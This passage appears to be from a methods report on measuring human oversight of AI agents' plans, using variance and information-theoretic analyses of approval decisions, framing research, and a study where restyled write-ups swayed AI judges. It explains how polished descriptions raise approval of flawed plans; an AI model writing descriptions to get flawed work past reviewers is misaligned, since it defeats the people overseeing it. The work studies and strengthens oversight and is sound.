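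That forecast treats instruments as a random facet, so the 33 new ones would have to be as varied as the population they represent. The existing five partly duplicate each other. Results from choosing between outcomes and from predicting that choice correlated at 0.99, and results from the two versions of the points task correlated at 0.86. The choice task and the points task described in words correlated at −0.29. Hung cannot rule out a scoring error behind the negative sign, though the choice task's near-zero correlation with the numerical version also suggests that the two tasks don't agree. Adding more formats from one family would produce agreement without showing that it extends to other families.

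Outcomes also vary widely around the average. For questions about keeping or losing human oversight, the coefficient was 0.894, so another set of formats would probably have separated the AI models in much the same way. For four other outcomes, including the deletion of an AI model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), the estimated variance between AI models was negative, and Hung set it to zero. The AI models may still differ on these outcomes, but the five instruments could not detect a difference.

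Applying the design to approvals would change what counts as signal. Hung was looking for what is distinctive about each AI model, so the signal was a stable AI model × outcome pattern. If managers replace AI models and plans replace outcomes, that term becomes plan × decider, the disagreement between managers about particular plans, and it counts as error. Managers would also be harder to test. Hung's AI models started afresh with each prompt, but a manager who rejected the blunt description on Monday may well remember it when shown the soothing one on Thursday.

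## What does information theory add to a split of variance?

In the worked example, the shares of variance depended on the choice of scale. Information-theoretic measures don't require that choice. They show how much knowing the plan, the presentation or the decider reduces uncertainty about the decision. They also give an upper limit on how much a decider can convey about a plan after seeing only its description.

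### Uncertainty in bits

The surprise of an outcome with probability p is log2(1/p), measured in bits. Entropy is the average surprise. If p is the approval rate, then

> H(decision) = p log2(1/p) + (1 − p) log2(1/(1 − p))

The entropy of a yes-or-no decision is 1 bit when half the requests are approved and zero when all of them are. It is 0.934 bits at the worked example's 65 percent approval rate, but only 0.194 bits at the 97 percent that Anthropic reported for permission prompts. A decision can't carry more information about anything than its own entropy, so even a flawless reviewer who approves 97 percent of prompts conveys at most 0.194 bits per prompt.

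Mutual information, written I, is the average drop in one variable's entropy from learning another. In the worked example, the two managers approve the sound plan 85 percent of the time, which leaves 0.610 bits of uncertainty about any one decision. They approve the flawed plan 45 percent of the time, which leaves 0.993 bits. The average is 0.801 bits, compared with 0.934 bits when the plan is unknown, so learning which plan it was removes 0.934 − 0.801 = 0.133 bits.

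The measure is symmetric, so learning the decision reduces uncertainty about the plan by as much as learning the plan reduces uncertainty about the decision. Someone who doesn't know which of the two plans a manager reviewed starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. An approval raises the probability that the plan was the sound one from 50 to 65 percent, and a refusal lowers it to 21 percent. On average, 0.867 bits of uncertainty remain, which is again a reduction of 0.133 bits.

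When there are only two plans, one sound and one flawed, information about the plan is also information about its quality (oversight information). With many plans, these two kinds of information can differ widely, as they did for the managers who checked only the price.

### The chain rule

Conditional mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty for someone who already knows a third thing. I(decision; presentation | plan), for instance, is what the presentation adds for a person who knows the plan. The chain rule uses these conditional terms to split the total exactly:

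> I(decision; plan, presentation, decider) = I(decision; plan) + I(decision; presentation | plan) + I(decision; decider | plan, presentation)

The table applies the rule to the eight cells. Small mismatches come from rounding.

| What the observer knows | Uncertainty left (bits) | Information added (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.934 | |
| Plan | 0.801 | 0.133 |
| Plan and presentation | 0.761 | 0.041 |
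| Plan, presentation and decider | 0.705 | 0.056 |

Together, the three components provide 0.229 bits. The other 0.705 bits are chance within the cells, which accounts for about 75 percent of the uncertainty, compared with 70 percent of the variance.

The total doesn't depend on the order, but the individual terms do. If the observer learns the decider first, then the presentation and finally the plan, the terms are 0.032, 0.038 and 0.159 bits. The plan adds 0.133 bits if it comes first and 0.159 if it comes last, so anyone who reports such a figure should say what the observer already knew.

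Taken alone, the plan gives 0.133 bits, and the presentation and the decider give 0.032 bits each. These add up to 0.197 bits, 0.032 short of the total. Part of the gap exists because polish raises approval more for the flawed plan (from 30 to 60 percent) than for the sound plan (from 80 to 90 percent). An observer who can't tell the plans apart sees only the average rise, from 55 to 75 percent, and learns less from the presentation (0.032 bits) than one who can (0.041 bits).

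The gap also has a purely mathematical cause. About 0.009 of the missing 0.032 bits belong to the three-way combination of plan, presentation and decider, although the three-way variance component in the same example is exactly zero.

### How Garner and McGill matched the two analyses

Garner and McGill began with two predictors and a criterion, which is the thing to be predicted. For approvals, the criterion is the decision, and the predictors could be the plan and the presentation.

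Variance analysis and uncertainty analysis both measure the total spread of the criterion first, then the spread that remains with one predictor held constant, and then the spread that remains with both held constant. Every other quantity comes from subtraction. The table shows the results for the worked example with the two managers pooled, so that differences between them count as error.

| Quantity | Variance | Uncertainty (bits) |
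|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.2275 | 0.934 |
| Left within each plan | 0.1875 | 0.801 |
| Left within each plan and presentation (error) | 0.1750 | 0.761 |
| Due to plan | 0.0400 | 0.133 |
| Due to presentation | 0.0100 | 0.032 |
| Due to presentation, within each plan | 0.0125 | 0.041 |
| Due to both together | 0.0525 | 0.173 |
| Interaction | 0.0025 | 0.008 |

The last row is the figure for both together minus the two separate figures. Garner and McGill point out that this partition only describes the data, so it needs no assumption about where the data came from. The analyst does need assumptions to draw conclusions about a wider population of plans or people.

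They also showed how to convert one analysis into the other if the criterion follows a normal distribution. The uncertainty of a normal variable, sorted into categories of equal width, is approximately

> U = ½ log2(2πe × variance) − log2(category width)

To find the information that the predictors provide, subtract the uncertainty calculated from the error variance from the uncertainty calculated from the total variance. The category width cancels, leaving ½ log2(total variance/error variance). If η² (eta squared) is the share of the variance that the predictors account for, the error variance is 1 − η² of the total, and the result becomes

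> information = −½ log2(1 − η²)

Approvals are not normally distributed, but the formula works fairly well in the worked example. For the plan, which accounts for 17.6 percent of the variance, it gives 0.139 bits, and the true value is 0.133. For all three sources together, which account for 29.7 percent, it gives 0.254 bits, and the true value is 0.229. The formula fails when prediction is nearly perfect. At an η² of 0.99 it gives 3.3 bits, but a yes-or-no answer can't convey more than one bit.

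The formula also shows why an interaction can appear in one analysis but not the other. Suppose two predictors each account for 25 percent of the variance and don't interact, so together they account for 50 percent. Each gives 0.208 bits alone, but together they give 0.5 bits, which leaves an interaction of 0.085 bits. This interaction appears because logarithms measure proportional reductions, and the second predictor removes a quarter of the original variance but a third of what remained after the first.

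Garner and McGill allow only uncertainty analysis when the criterion's values are just names or ranks. When the distances between values mean something, variance analysis keeps that information, which uncertainty analysis discards. Either analysis works for a plain yes or no. But if the shop's managers can also send a request back with questions, someone would have to decide whether "sent back" is worth 0.5 or 0.2 before calculating a variance. Entropy can be calculated by counting "sent back" as a third category, without giving it a number.

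A score in bits doesn't depend on the criterion's unit of measurement, so Garner and McGill saw bits as a way to compare experiments whose criteria use different scales. The approval rate still limits the score. For many purposes, they thought it reasonable to calculate both the information and variance measures and compare them, and that seems right for approvals too.

### Why an ordinary approval log gives no separate shares

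So far, each plan has appeared equally often in each presentation, so the two predictors have no association, or are orthogonal. An experimenter can arrange this, but in an ordinary approval log plan and presentation are probably associated, because an engineer who plans a migration carefully is also likely to describe it well.

Suppose the managers approve each of the four combinations of plan and description at the same rate as before, and half the plans are still sound. But now 90 percent of the sound plans and 10 percent of the flawed ones have polished descriptions.

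| Information about the decision (bits) | Balanced experiment | Ordinary log |
|---|---|---|
| Plan alone | 0.133 | 0.257 |
| Presentation alone | 0.032 | 0.219 |
| Both together | 0.173 | 0.273 |
| Interaction | 0.008 | −0.204 |
| Presentation, given the plan | 0.041 | 0.015 |
| Plan, given the presentation | 0.141 | 0.053 |

Presentation now seems to matter seven times as much as before, although nobody's behaviour has changed. Most of this apparent importance comes from the plan, because polished descriptions now tend to accompany sound plans, which managers approve more often. The separate figures for plan and presentation add up to 0.476 bits, but the two together provide only 0.273 bits, so the interaction must be negative.

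Garner and McGill traced the negative sign to an identity:

> interaction = I(plan; presentation | decision) − I(plan; presentation)

In a balanced experiment, the two predictors share no information, so their interaction can't be negative. In the log, plan and presentation share 0.531 bits overall and 0.327 bits given the decision, so their interaction is −0.204 bits. Interaction variance can also be negative if an analyst applies the simple subtractions to unbalanced data, because it then includes a covariance term.

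If every sound plan had a polished description and every flawed plan had a plain one, the plan alone, the presentation alone, and the two together would each give 0.296 bits of information. Garner and McGill concluded that when predictors are correlated, "the concept of interaction is almost meaningless", and that an analyst should interpret only the combined figure.

The last two rows of the table still don't fully divide the information between the plan and the presentation. The presentation adds 0.015 bits to what the plan provides, and the plan adds 0.053 to what the presentation provides, but the remaining 0.204 of the 0.273 bits could be credited to either. An analyst with a large log could do somewhat better by estimating the four approval rates from the log and recalculating as if all four combinations were equally common. This relies entirely on the unusual cases, which are flawed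 plans with polished descriptions and sound plans with plain ones. If those cases differ in some other way, for example because a rushed engineer wrote most of the plain descriptions of sound plans on busy days, the recalculated figures will be wrong too.

The interaction term goes back to McGill (1954), in *Multivariate information transmission*, and its negative values have long been hard to interpret. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, explained them by separating redundancy, the information that either source would supply by itself, from synergy, the information that only the combination supplies. The interaction term is synergy minus redundancy, so it is negative when redundancy is larger and can be close to zero when both are large.

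Williams and Beer define redundancy by taking the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources give about each possible outcome, then averaging across outcomes. For the approval log, this gives 0.219 bits of redundancy, 0.038 from the plan only, none from the presentation only, and 0.015 of synergy. None of these amounts is negative, but they don't show what caused the decisions. In the balanced experiment, all 0.032 bits from the presentation count as redundant under this definition, even though plan and presentation are unrelated. Researchers have since proposed several other definitions with different properties.

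### The description as a ceiling

Suppose a manager knows nothing about a migration except what the request contains. The quality of the plan can then affect the decision only through the description, and the data-processing inequality applies:

> I(plan quality; decision) ≤ I(plan quality; description)

The decision can't convey more about the plan's quality than the description does. Bun (2019) proves this in *Introduction to Information Complexity* by applying the chain rule in two orders to the information that the description and decision together give about quality. If we start with the description, the total is I(plan quality; description), because whatever else influenced the manager has no connection with this plan's quality and so the decision adds nothing. If we start with the decision, the total is I(plan quality; decision) plus whatever the description adds, which can't be negative.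 The two totals are equal, so I(plan quality; decision) can't exceed I(plan quality; description).

For example, suppose half of all migrations have the flaw from the worked example and delete the old records too early. The descriptions of 40 percent of these flawed migrations mention the early deletion, and no other description does. The descriptions then carry 0.236 bits about quality, out of the 1 bit needed to tell which migrations are flawed. The decisions of a manager who reads every word and refuses every request that mentions early deletion also carry 0.236 bits. This manager still approves 60 percent of the flawed plans, and more training or time would not improve on that without better descriptions.

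A second manager skims and notices only half of the mentions, so this manager's decisions carry 0.108 bits. Both managers score poorly against a perfect 1 bit, but the first reaches the ceiling by using all the available information, while the second uses less than half of it. A low score therefore doesn't show by itself that the decider was careless, and assigning blame requires measuring the description as well.

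A real request can have a low ceiling because the decisive fact is outside the request, as with the invoice file that Hossain and colleagues describe. Summarising or rewording a description can't raise the ceiling unless the writer draws on something outside the description. At most, a better layout can help people get closer to the ceiling.

The inequality also applies to how an analyst codes the data. Paninski (2003) uses it in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* to show that sorting two variables into categories cannot raise the information between them, as long as the analyst fixes the categories without looking at the data. If a study sorts all descriptions into "plain" and "polished", the true information in the presentation is at least as high as the figure for those two categories. Tone, length and the order of the facts may add further information.

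### What outside knowledge changes

Many deciders know things that aren't in the request. The manager may have run the last migration, or may telephone the engineer. The ceiling then becomes

> I(plan quality; decision) ≤ I(plan quality; description) + I(plan quality; outside knowledge | description)

The last term can be large even when neither the description nor the outside knowledge is useful alone. Suppose a request reads "delete the copy on server A", and the shop's live records are equally likely to be on server A or server B. The plan is sound if they are on B. The manager learns nothing about whether the plan is sound from the text alone, or from knowing where the records are but not which copy the agent will delete. With both facts, the manager can be certain. Williams and Beer use the same logical structure, the exclusive-or, as the standard example of synergy.

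Judging a description only by what a stranger could learn from it would therefore be a mistake. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes a similar point about AI advice, where the relevant quantity is usually the joint value of the AI's signal and the person's own, rather than the value of the AI's signal alone. But if an agent writes the description and the person has no other access to the work, the last term in the formula is zero. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight of AI agents is meaningful only if the person can "independently see into the loop".

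An analyst can check whether deciders use outside knowledge by testing whether their decisions help predict plan quality once the description is known, that is, whether I(plan quality; decision | description) is above zero. A positive value can also result from how requests are assigned. If whoever assigns them uses outside knowledge to send riskier migrations to the strict manager, refusals will be more common among flawed plans even if that manager reads none of the requests.

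Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, ask much the same question in terms of payoffs. They calculate the average payoff an ideal decision-maker would get from using an AI's predictions alone, and from using the predictions and the human decisions together. The difference is what the humans could contribute. They assume that any information people use will eventually show up as variation in their decisions.

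A signal can carry information, measured in bits, without improving a decision. In an example from Guo and colleagues, getting caught in the rain without an umbrella is a loss of 100 and carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 50, so an umbrella is worth taking when the chance of rain is above one in three. A forecast that only moves the chance between 5 and 25 percent carries some information, but it has no value for this choice because leaving the umbrella at home is always best. Similarly, if a refusal raises the chance of a flaw from 1 to 3 percent, whether it is worth acting on depends on how much harm the flaw would do and how much harm a delay would do.

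### Estimating information from real decisions

The figures above all come from known probabilities. With real decisions, the simplest approach is to put the observed frequencies into the formulas. The result, called the plug-in estimate, is too high on average. Suppose two managers each approve half of all requests at random, and we record five decisions from each. In about three in four such samples, their approval counts will differ, and the plug-in estimate will be above zero even though the decider makes no difference. Because the estimate can't fall below zero, other samples can't offset these errors.

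Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of the error from an old result about entropy. With m categories and n observations, the plug-in entropy is too low by about (m − 1)/2n. That is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 (0.693) converts it to bits. Mutual information equals the entropy of one variable plus the entropy of the other, minus the entropy of the pair. If the variables have r and s categories, the pair has rs, and the three errors combine to

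> bias in bits ≈ (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2n ln 2)

Subtracting this amount is called the Miller–Madow correction. Bâ shows that it doesn't increase the variance of the estimate and that it brings the average estimate close to zero when the two variables are independent.

In the worked example, with 80 decisions, eight cells and two answers, the expected bias is 7/(160 × 0.693), or 0.063 bits, which is more than a quarter of the true total of 0.229. The problem is worse for the interaction of plan and presentation, where the expected bias of 0.009 bits is as large as the interaction itself. Reducing that bias to a tenth of the interaction's true value would take about 850 decisions.

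The correction removes the bias only on average. The 80 invented decisions matched the true probabilities exactly, so their plug-in estimate would be 0.229 and the correction would wrongly reduce it to 0.166.

The bias grows with the number of categories, so it can distort comparisons between facets. In a log of 500 decisions by 40 identical managers, chance alone should make the manager's identity appear to carry about 0.056 bits of information. The choice between two equally persuasive styles of description would appear to carry about 0.001 bits. Someone who compared the raw figures would conclude that the choice of manager matters about 40 times as much as the choice of style, although neither has any effect.

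Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, found a related pattern in simulated and real recordings of brain activity. Estimates of the information two sources carry jointly are more biased than estimates for either source alone, and synergy is much more biased than redundancy. If a small study of approvals finds striking synergy between manager and wording, the result could easily come from this bias.

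The Miller–Madow correction works only when there are many samples per category. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tested it on artificial neural networks and reports an average correction of 0.114 bits when there was less than one category per 20 samples. With more than three categories per 10 samples, the average correction was 3.739 bits, and some corrected values fell as low as −3.169 bits. An analyst who sees a negative value can tell that something has gone wrong, but other corrections in the same test failed without any such sign.

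An AI agent may never write the same description twice, so a table of approval decisions by description can have only one decision per category. Each description then predicts its decision perfectly, and the plug-in information equals the full entropy of the decisions, which is 0.934 bits at a 65 percent approval rate. The Miller–Madow correction subtracts about 0.72 bits, leaving 0.21. That estimate looks plausible, but it would be the same if the managers had decided by tossing a weighted coin, in which case the true information would be zero. The only remedy is to group the descriptions by a few features chosen in advance.

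A narrow confidence interval is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate, because the interval may be centred on the wrong value. Paninski shows that standard intervals can drastically understate the error, and that corrected estimates may still be badly biased when data are sparse.

A significance test checks only whether the measured information could have arisen by chance. Garner and McGill give one based on the chi-square distribution. If the predictors have no connection with the decision, 1.3863 × the number of decisions × the information in bits approximately follows that distribution. For the 80 decisions, this value is 14.7 for the plan, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. It is 3.55 for the presentation, which falls just short, although we know in this example that the presentation's effect is real.

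A permutation test relies less on theory. The analyst shuffles the labels "plain" and "polished" among the decisions, recalculates the information, and repeats this many times. Shuffling destroys any real connection between labels and decisions, so the results show how much information appears by chance. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms*, a study of brain cells, used 100 shuffles. It estimated the bias as the average of the shuffled values, and counted a cell as informative only if the real value exceeded the largest shuffled one.

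Subtracting the shuffled average can remove too much when some combinations never occur, as Panzeri and Treves (1996) explain in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*. If a manager refuses every deletion, shuffling the plans moves approvals into cells that were always empty, and the extra occupied cells inflate the estimated bias. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* describes the shuffle correction as slightly too severe when the true information is high and more accurate when it is low, which is when a correction matters most.

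The shuffle also has to match the study's design. To test the effect of presentation in a crossed experiment, the analyst should shuffle the labels separately for each combination of plan and manager, which preserves differences between plans and between managers. If each manager saw only one style, the analyst must keep all of that manager's decisions together when shuffling. Twenty managers with 12 decisions each provide 20 independent units for this test, and treating the 240 decisions as independent would make chance differences between managers look like an effect of the wording.

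## How can the description change while the plan stays the same?

A study of presentation has to change the description while keeping the plan the same. The two rarely vary separately in ordinary logs, so an experimenter has to write alternative descriptions and then show that they describe the same plan. The online shop's two requests would fail that check, because a reader could take "tidied away" to mean archived. If a manager approves that request and refuses the one that says "permanently deleted", it may be because the manager thinks they describe different plans.

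### Same facts, or same facts that matter

Under a strict standard, two descriptions present the same plan if whenever one is true, the other must be true, which psychologists call logical equivalence. A looser standard requires only that both state the same facts relevant to the decision, so that a careful reader with plenty of time would make the same decision from either text.

"90 percent of these migrations succeed" and "10 percent of these migrations fail" pass both tests, as long as every migration counts as either a success or a failure. If some finish with a few records missing and the company counts them as neither, the second sentence no longer follows from the first.

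Moving the warning about deletion into a footnote also passes both tests, although a hurried manager is more likely to miss it there. The tests concern what the request contains, and the study is meant to measure what the manager takes in from it. But if the warning moves to a separate document that the manager has to ask for, the request no longer contains it. A study therefore needs a rule about where the request ends, such as "everything the decider can open from the approval screen".

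A five-line summary and a 2,000-line log can't pass the strict test, but they may pass the looser one, depending on the plan. Suppose the log shows that the agent will delete the old records before checking the new copy, and the summary omits this. The two texts are then not equivalent. For a sound migration, a summary of the same length and style may omit nothing important. Someone therefore has to check each pair of texts instead of approving summaries as a style. Flawed plans need the closest check because a summary can omit the flaw. Without this check, the effect of a missing fact could be mistaken for an interaction between plan and presentation.

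A confident tone is harder to classify. "The migration will take 40 minutes" and "the migration should take about 40 minutes" make different claims, because the second allows for an overrun. If an overrun would matter, the pair fails both tests. A study of tone alone would keep every probability and range the same and vary only features such as rhythm, emphasis and enthusiasm. Real confident descriptions often overclaim as well, so a study that copies them measures the combined effect of tone and content.

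Extra context can also change a judgment when the main facts stay fixed. In *An Unclear Gap*, Roush and Sood (2026) showed Americans the same small falls in unemployment and inflation, in questions that mentioned either President Obama (a Democrat) or the Republican Congress. People rated the changes 5 to 10 points lower on a 100-point scale when the question named the opposing party. Few would say that the name should affect whether unemployment "got better", but in an approval, the name of the engineer behind a plan may be a good reason to trust it. A study should either keep the name the same in every version or vary it as a separate facet.

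The looser standard is more useful for approvals, because few real rewordings meet the strict one. To apply it, someone has to decide which facts matter, preferably by listing them before anyone writes the descriptions. For the migration, the list might include the length of the outage, the date, what happens to the old copy and the order of the steps. Every description must then include every item on the list.

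### What a choice of words gives away

Two descriptions can state the same facts and still justify different decisions. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued that a reader learns something from the writer's choice of one wording over another. They call two wordings information equivalent only if the reader can infer nothing relevant to the decision from that choice.

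The argument follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose half the shop's engineers feel confident about their migrations and half feel worried. Of the confident ones, 80 percent write "90 percent succeed" and the rest write "10 percent fail". Of the worried ones, 40 percent write the success rate and the rest write the failure rate. When a manager reads "90 percent succeed", the probability that the engineer is confident is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.20), or 67 percent. When the manager reads "10 percent fail", it is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.30), or 25 percent. If confident engineers' migrations succeed more often than worried engineers' do, the manager is right to prefer the first request.

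People tend to mention whatever has come up more than expected. *Framing Effects and Rationality*, by Sher and McKenzie, describes an experiment in which participants rolled a die with black and white sides six times and reported the result. Some dice had one black side and some had five. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83 percent of those whose die had one black side reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36 percent of those whose die had five.

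Readers seem to notice this. In another experiment, participants poured water from a full glass into an empty one. They were more likely to hand over the glass that had started full when the experimenter asked for "a half-empty cup" than when the experimenter asked for "a half-full cup". A third experiment was closer to an approval. Participants read about either a brilliant research team or a hopeless one, with identical success rates, and then described the team to a supervisor. Those who had read about the brilliant team were much more likely than the others to give its success rate instead of its failure rate.

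*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) adds a second defence of people who respond to wording. A manager may have no settled view on whether a faster database is worth a 40-minute outage. If neither answer is better by the manager's own values, it isn't an error to approve under one wording and refuse under another. This seems right as a defence of the manager, but the wording still determined the outcome, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the sign-off. The defence also doesn't cover plans that the manager would certainly reject if they noticed a particular flaw.

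### Telling deciders that chance chose the words

An experimenter can remove the signal by choosing the wording at random. Plans from confident and worried engineers are then equally likely to get either sentence, so the sentence is no longer evidence about the engineer. But a manager who doesn't know the wording was random will still draw the usual conclusions from it.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, demonstrated the problem in an experiment where 3,080 Americans read about a country developing nuclear weapons. A random half read that it was a democracy, and the others read that it was not. The researchers then asked about ten background features, including the country's wealth, religion and alliances. The two groups' average beliefs differed on all ten. Asking people to think of the country in the abstract hardly reduced these differences,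 and stating some background facts reduced them mainly for those facts.

The most effective remedy was to build chance into the story. In this version, an officer shot at the president of a fragile democracy. Some respondents read that the president died and the army took over, while others read that the president survived and the country remained a democracy. Because chance explained whether the democracy survived, respondents inferred much less about the country's background.

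People can draw inferences even from the result of an explicit lottery. In another experiment, respondents read that their employer gave out free day-care places by lottery, and that they had either won or lost. Winners and losers still differed somewhat in their beliefs about the employer. Dafoe and colleagues suggest winners may have inferred that there were plenty of places. In an approval study, the notice should therefore also give the odds, for example: "A computer picked this description from four, each equally likely, and the engineer had no say in it."

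The evidence that such a notice works is mixed. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,211 participants. When the speaker appeared to have less freedom to choose the frame, the framing effect weakened only occasionally, mostly when the same person saw both frames. It weakened consistently when the speaker was a competitor instead of a collaborator. People thus discount a speaker's words more readily when the speaker has opposing interests than when the speaker had little freedom to choose them.

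Some of the effect may not depend on inference. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the older explanation that people prefer beef labelled "75% lean" to beef labelled "25% fat" because "lean" has more pleasant associations. Telling people that the wording was chosen at random gives them no reason to lose those associations.

Whether to give the notice depends on which effect the experimenter wants to measure. In everyday work, engineers choose their own words and managers draw conclusions from them, so an experiment without the notice comes closer to measuring the presentation effect that occurs in practice, while one with the notice comes closer to measuring the effect of wording alone. An experimenter who gives the notice to a random half of the deciders can compare the two effects, and the difference estimates how much of the presentation effect comes from deciders treating the words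 as a signal.

Announcing the procedure also tells deciders what the study is about, and they might change their behaviour to suit it, though this is probably less of a problem than it seems. Mummolo and Peterson, in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the experimenter hoped to find. Telling them did not change the effects.

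### When the presentation ought to matter

A change in presentation can improve a decision. If a request shows the steps of a migration in order, a manager may notice that the deletion comes before the check. The manager might miss this if the same facts were in one long paragraph. Nielsen argues in *The Framing Effect in UX* that every presentation involves framing, so designers should choose the one that people understand best.

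The size of the presentation component doesn't show whether the effect of a description is good or bad. In the worked example, switching from polished to plain descriptions would lower approvals of the sound plan from 90 to 80 percent and approvals of the flawed plan from 60 to 30 percent. The information that a decision carries about plan quality would rise from 0.091 to 0.191 bits. The presentation component is 0.01 whichever description the shop uses, so a study should report approval rates for sound and flawed plans separately for each version.

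Trying to reduce the presentation share to zero can be a mistake, because managers who approve everything unread are also unaffected by wording. A better aim is a description that makes the relevant facts hard to miss. For percentages, the description can give both figures, as in "90 percent succeed and 10 percent fail". *Looking at Both Sides of the Coin* (Kreiner and Gamliel, 2015) reports that messages containing both frames can weaken the framing effect.

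### Checking a set of rewrites

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, August 2026) tested rewriting on a large scale, with research ideas in place of plans and AI models in place of human deciders. The study used 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote each one in different styles. For example, one style was wordy, one presented the idea as part of a grand vision, and one stated its claims with more certainty. The strongest style, "Ultimate Hype", combined grand vision, claims of novelty and promises of practical impact.

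To check the rewrites, two annotators compared 320 randomly chosen pairs of original and variant. They judged whether the two versions had the same substance, including the research question, method, constraints and contribution, whether they seemed equally good, and whether they differed mainly in presentation. The annotators settled disagreements without seeing the AI judges' scores. Someone who knows that a rewrite changed a score may start looking for a factual difference to explain it.

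The annotators found that 93.1 percent of the pairs kept the substance, 90.9 percent seemed equal in quality and 97.9 percent differed mainly in presentation. The last figure is the highest but the least useful, because it includes pairs in which some substance had changed. These make up at least 4.8 percent of all pairs, the difference between the first and last figures. For a study of approvals, 93.1 percent is the relevant figure.

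Ji and colleagues also give results for 40 pairs in each of six styles. Simple paraphrases kept the substance in 97.5 percent of pairs, confident rewrites in 92.5 percent and Ultimate Hype in 87.5 percent. With only 40 pairs, the true figure for Ultimate Hype could plausibly be between 74 and 95 percent. The rewrites most likely to sway a decider are thus also the most likely to have changed the facts.

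These failures make small presentation effects hard to interpret. If 6.9 percent of pairs differ in substance, and every such difference changes the decision, the experimenter would see 6.9 percent of decisions change even if style had no effect. Faulty rewrites alone could then explain a presentation effect of 5 percentage points, but not one of 30. The obvious remedy is to check every pair and repair or drop the failures before collecting decisions.

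Annotators who compare two texts side by side can spot a missing fact, but they can't show what someone would infer from one text alone. To find that out, the experimenter can use what Dafoe and colleagues call a placebo test. Separate groups of readers each see one version and answer questions about things the wording shouldn't affect, such as whether a backup exists or how many migrations the engineer has run before. If readers of the polished text more often assume there is a backup, the versions are not information equivalent.

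A small test that finds no significant difference proves little, because it could easily miss a real one. It is better to set a margin in advance, say 5 percentage points, and accept the versions only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

### What the rewrites did to AI judges

The AI judges scored each idea for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. Ji and colleagues measured sensitivity to style as the average absolute difference between the score of a restyled idea and that of a simple paraphrase. For four general-purpose models, tested with and without background literature, the average difference was 0.566 points.

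Clarity scores changed most, by 1.185 points on average, followed by feasibility scores at 0.702. The change in clarity may be partly justified, because a wordy rewrite can be less clear. The change in feasibility is harder to justify if the method stayed the same. But the measure ignores the direction of each change, so a judge that randomly gave the same text slightly different scores each time would appear sensitive to style even if style had no effect on it.

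The changes in score also affected the rankings. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas, restyling changed 4.6 percent of the top five's membership and 15.9 percent of the top 30's. A funder who supported only the top ideas would have funded some different projects because of the style of the write-up.

The study also included rewrites meant to change the substance. Some removed supporting detail or introduced a logical weakness, and others added useful content. The four models gave the stronger of two versions a higher score in only 50.4 percent of comparisons, counting ties as failures. When the stronger version was plain and the weaker one had persuasive packaging, the stronger one scored higher 55.4 percent of the time.

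Without these comparisons, OpenReviewer, a specialised judge model trained to review scientific papers, would have looked excellent. Its style gap was only 0.078 points when it had a fixed set of background papers, but in the same setting it never scored the stronger version above the weaker one. Ji and colleagues call this score collapse: the judge gives nearly the same score to everything.

Prompting the four general-purpose models to adjust for style left the average gap almost unchanged, at 0.581 points. A separate model trained to label the style of each text lowered the gap only to 0.501, but raised recognition of the stronger version to 75.9 percent. All the judges were open models, some of them small, so the figures may not hold for the strongest current systems. They are even less likely to hold for people, though the method transfers more easily.

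Rewriting can also show that presentation is not the main problem. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges marked real students' mathematics much less accurately than they marked AI-written solutions. Rewriting the solutions to transfer their surface style did not close the gap.

### A rotated layout

A manager who remembers refusing one version of a plan may refuse another just to be consistent. Each decider should therefore see each plan only once, and different deciders should see different versions. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, call this a counterbalanced design and describe it for two conditions, but it extends easily to more.

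Suppose a study has 40 deciders, 24 plans and four versions of each plan, A to D. The experimenter randomly divides the deciders into four groups of ten and the plans into four sets of six, and rotates the versions:

| | Plans 1–6 | Plans 7–12 | Plans 13–18 | Plans 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Group 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Group 3 | C | D | A | B |
| Group 4 | D | A | B | C |

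Each decider makes 24 decisions, six in each version. The study collects 960 decisions, a quarter of the 3,840 in a fully crossed design. Each decider should get the plans in a different random order, so that fatigue doesn't always affect the same plans.

| Component | Can the layout estimate it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Yes | 40 decisions on each plan |
| Decider | Yes | 24 decisions by each decider |
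| Presentation | Yes, roughly | 240 decisions in each version, but only four versions |
| Plan × presentation | Yes | Ten deciders judge each plan in each version |
| Decider × presentation | Yes | Each decider judges six plans in each version |
| Plan × decider | No | Each decider judges each plan once |
| Plan × decider × presentation | No | Each decider judges each plan once |
| Occasion variation | No | Nobody judges the same version of a plan twice |

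The last three components end up together in the residual.

Chance differences in who judged what also affect the comparison of versions. If group 1 happens to be especially suspicious of plans 1 to 6, version A will look less persuasive than it is. Random allocation to groups and sets keeps these differences from systematically favouring any version, so they add noise but not bias.

An analyst can fit the model with lmer:

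> decision ~ 1 + (1 | plan) + (1 | decider) + (1 | presentation) + (1 | plan:presentation) + (1 | decider:presentation)

Each bracketed term specifies one variance component, and the model estimates the residual automatically. The related function glmer fits the same model on the latent scale.

### How precise the comparison would be

The precision of a comparison between two versions follows from the components. The sampling variance of the difference between their approval rates is

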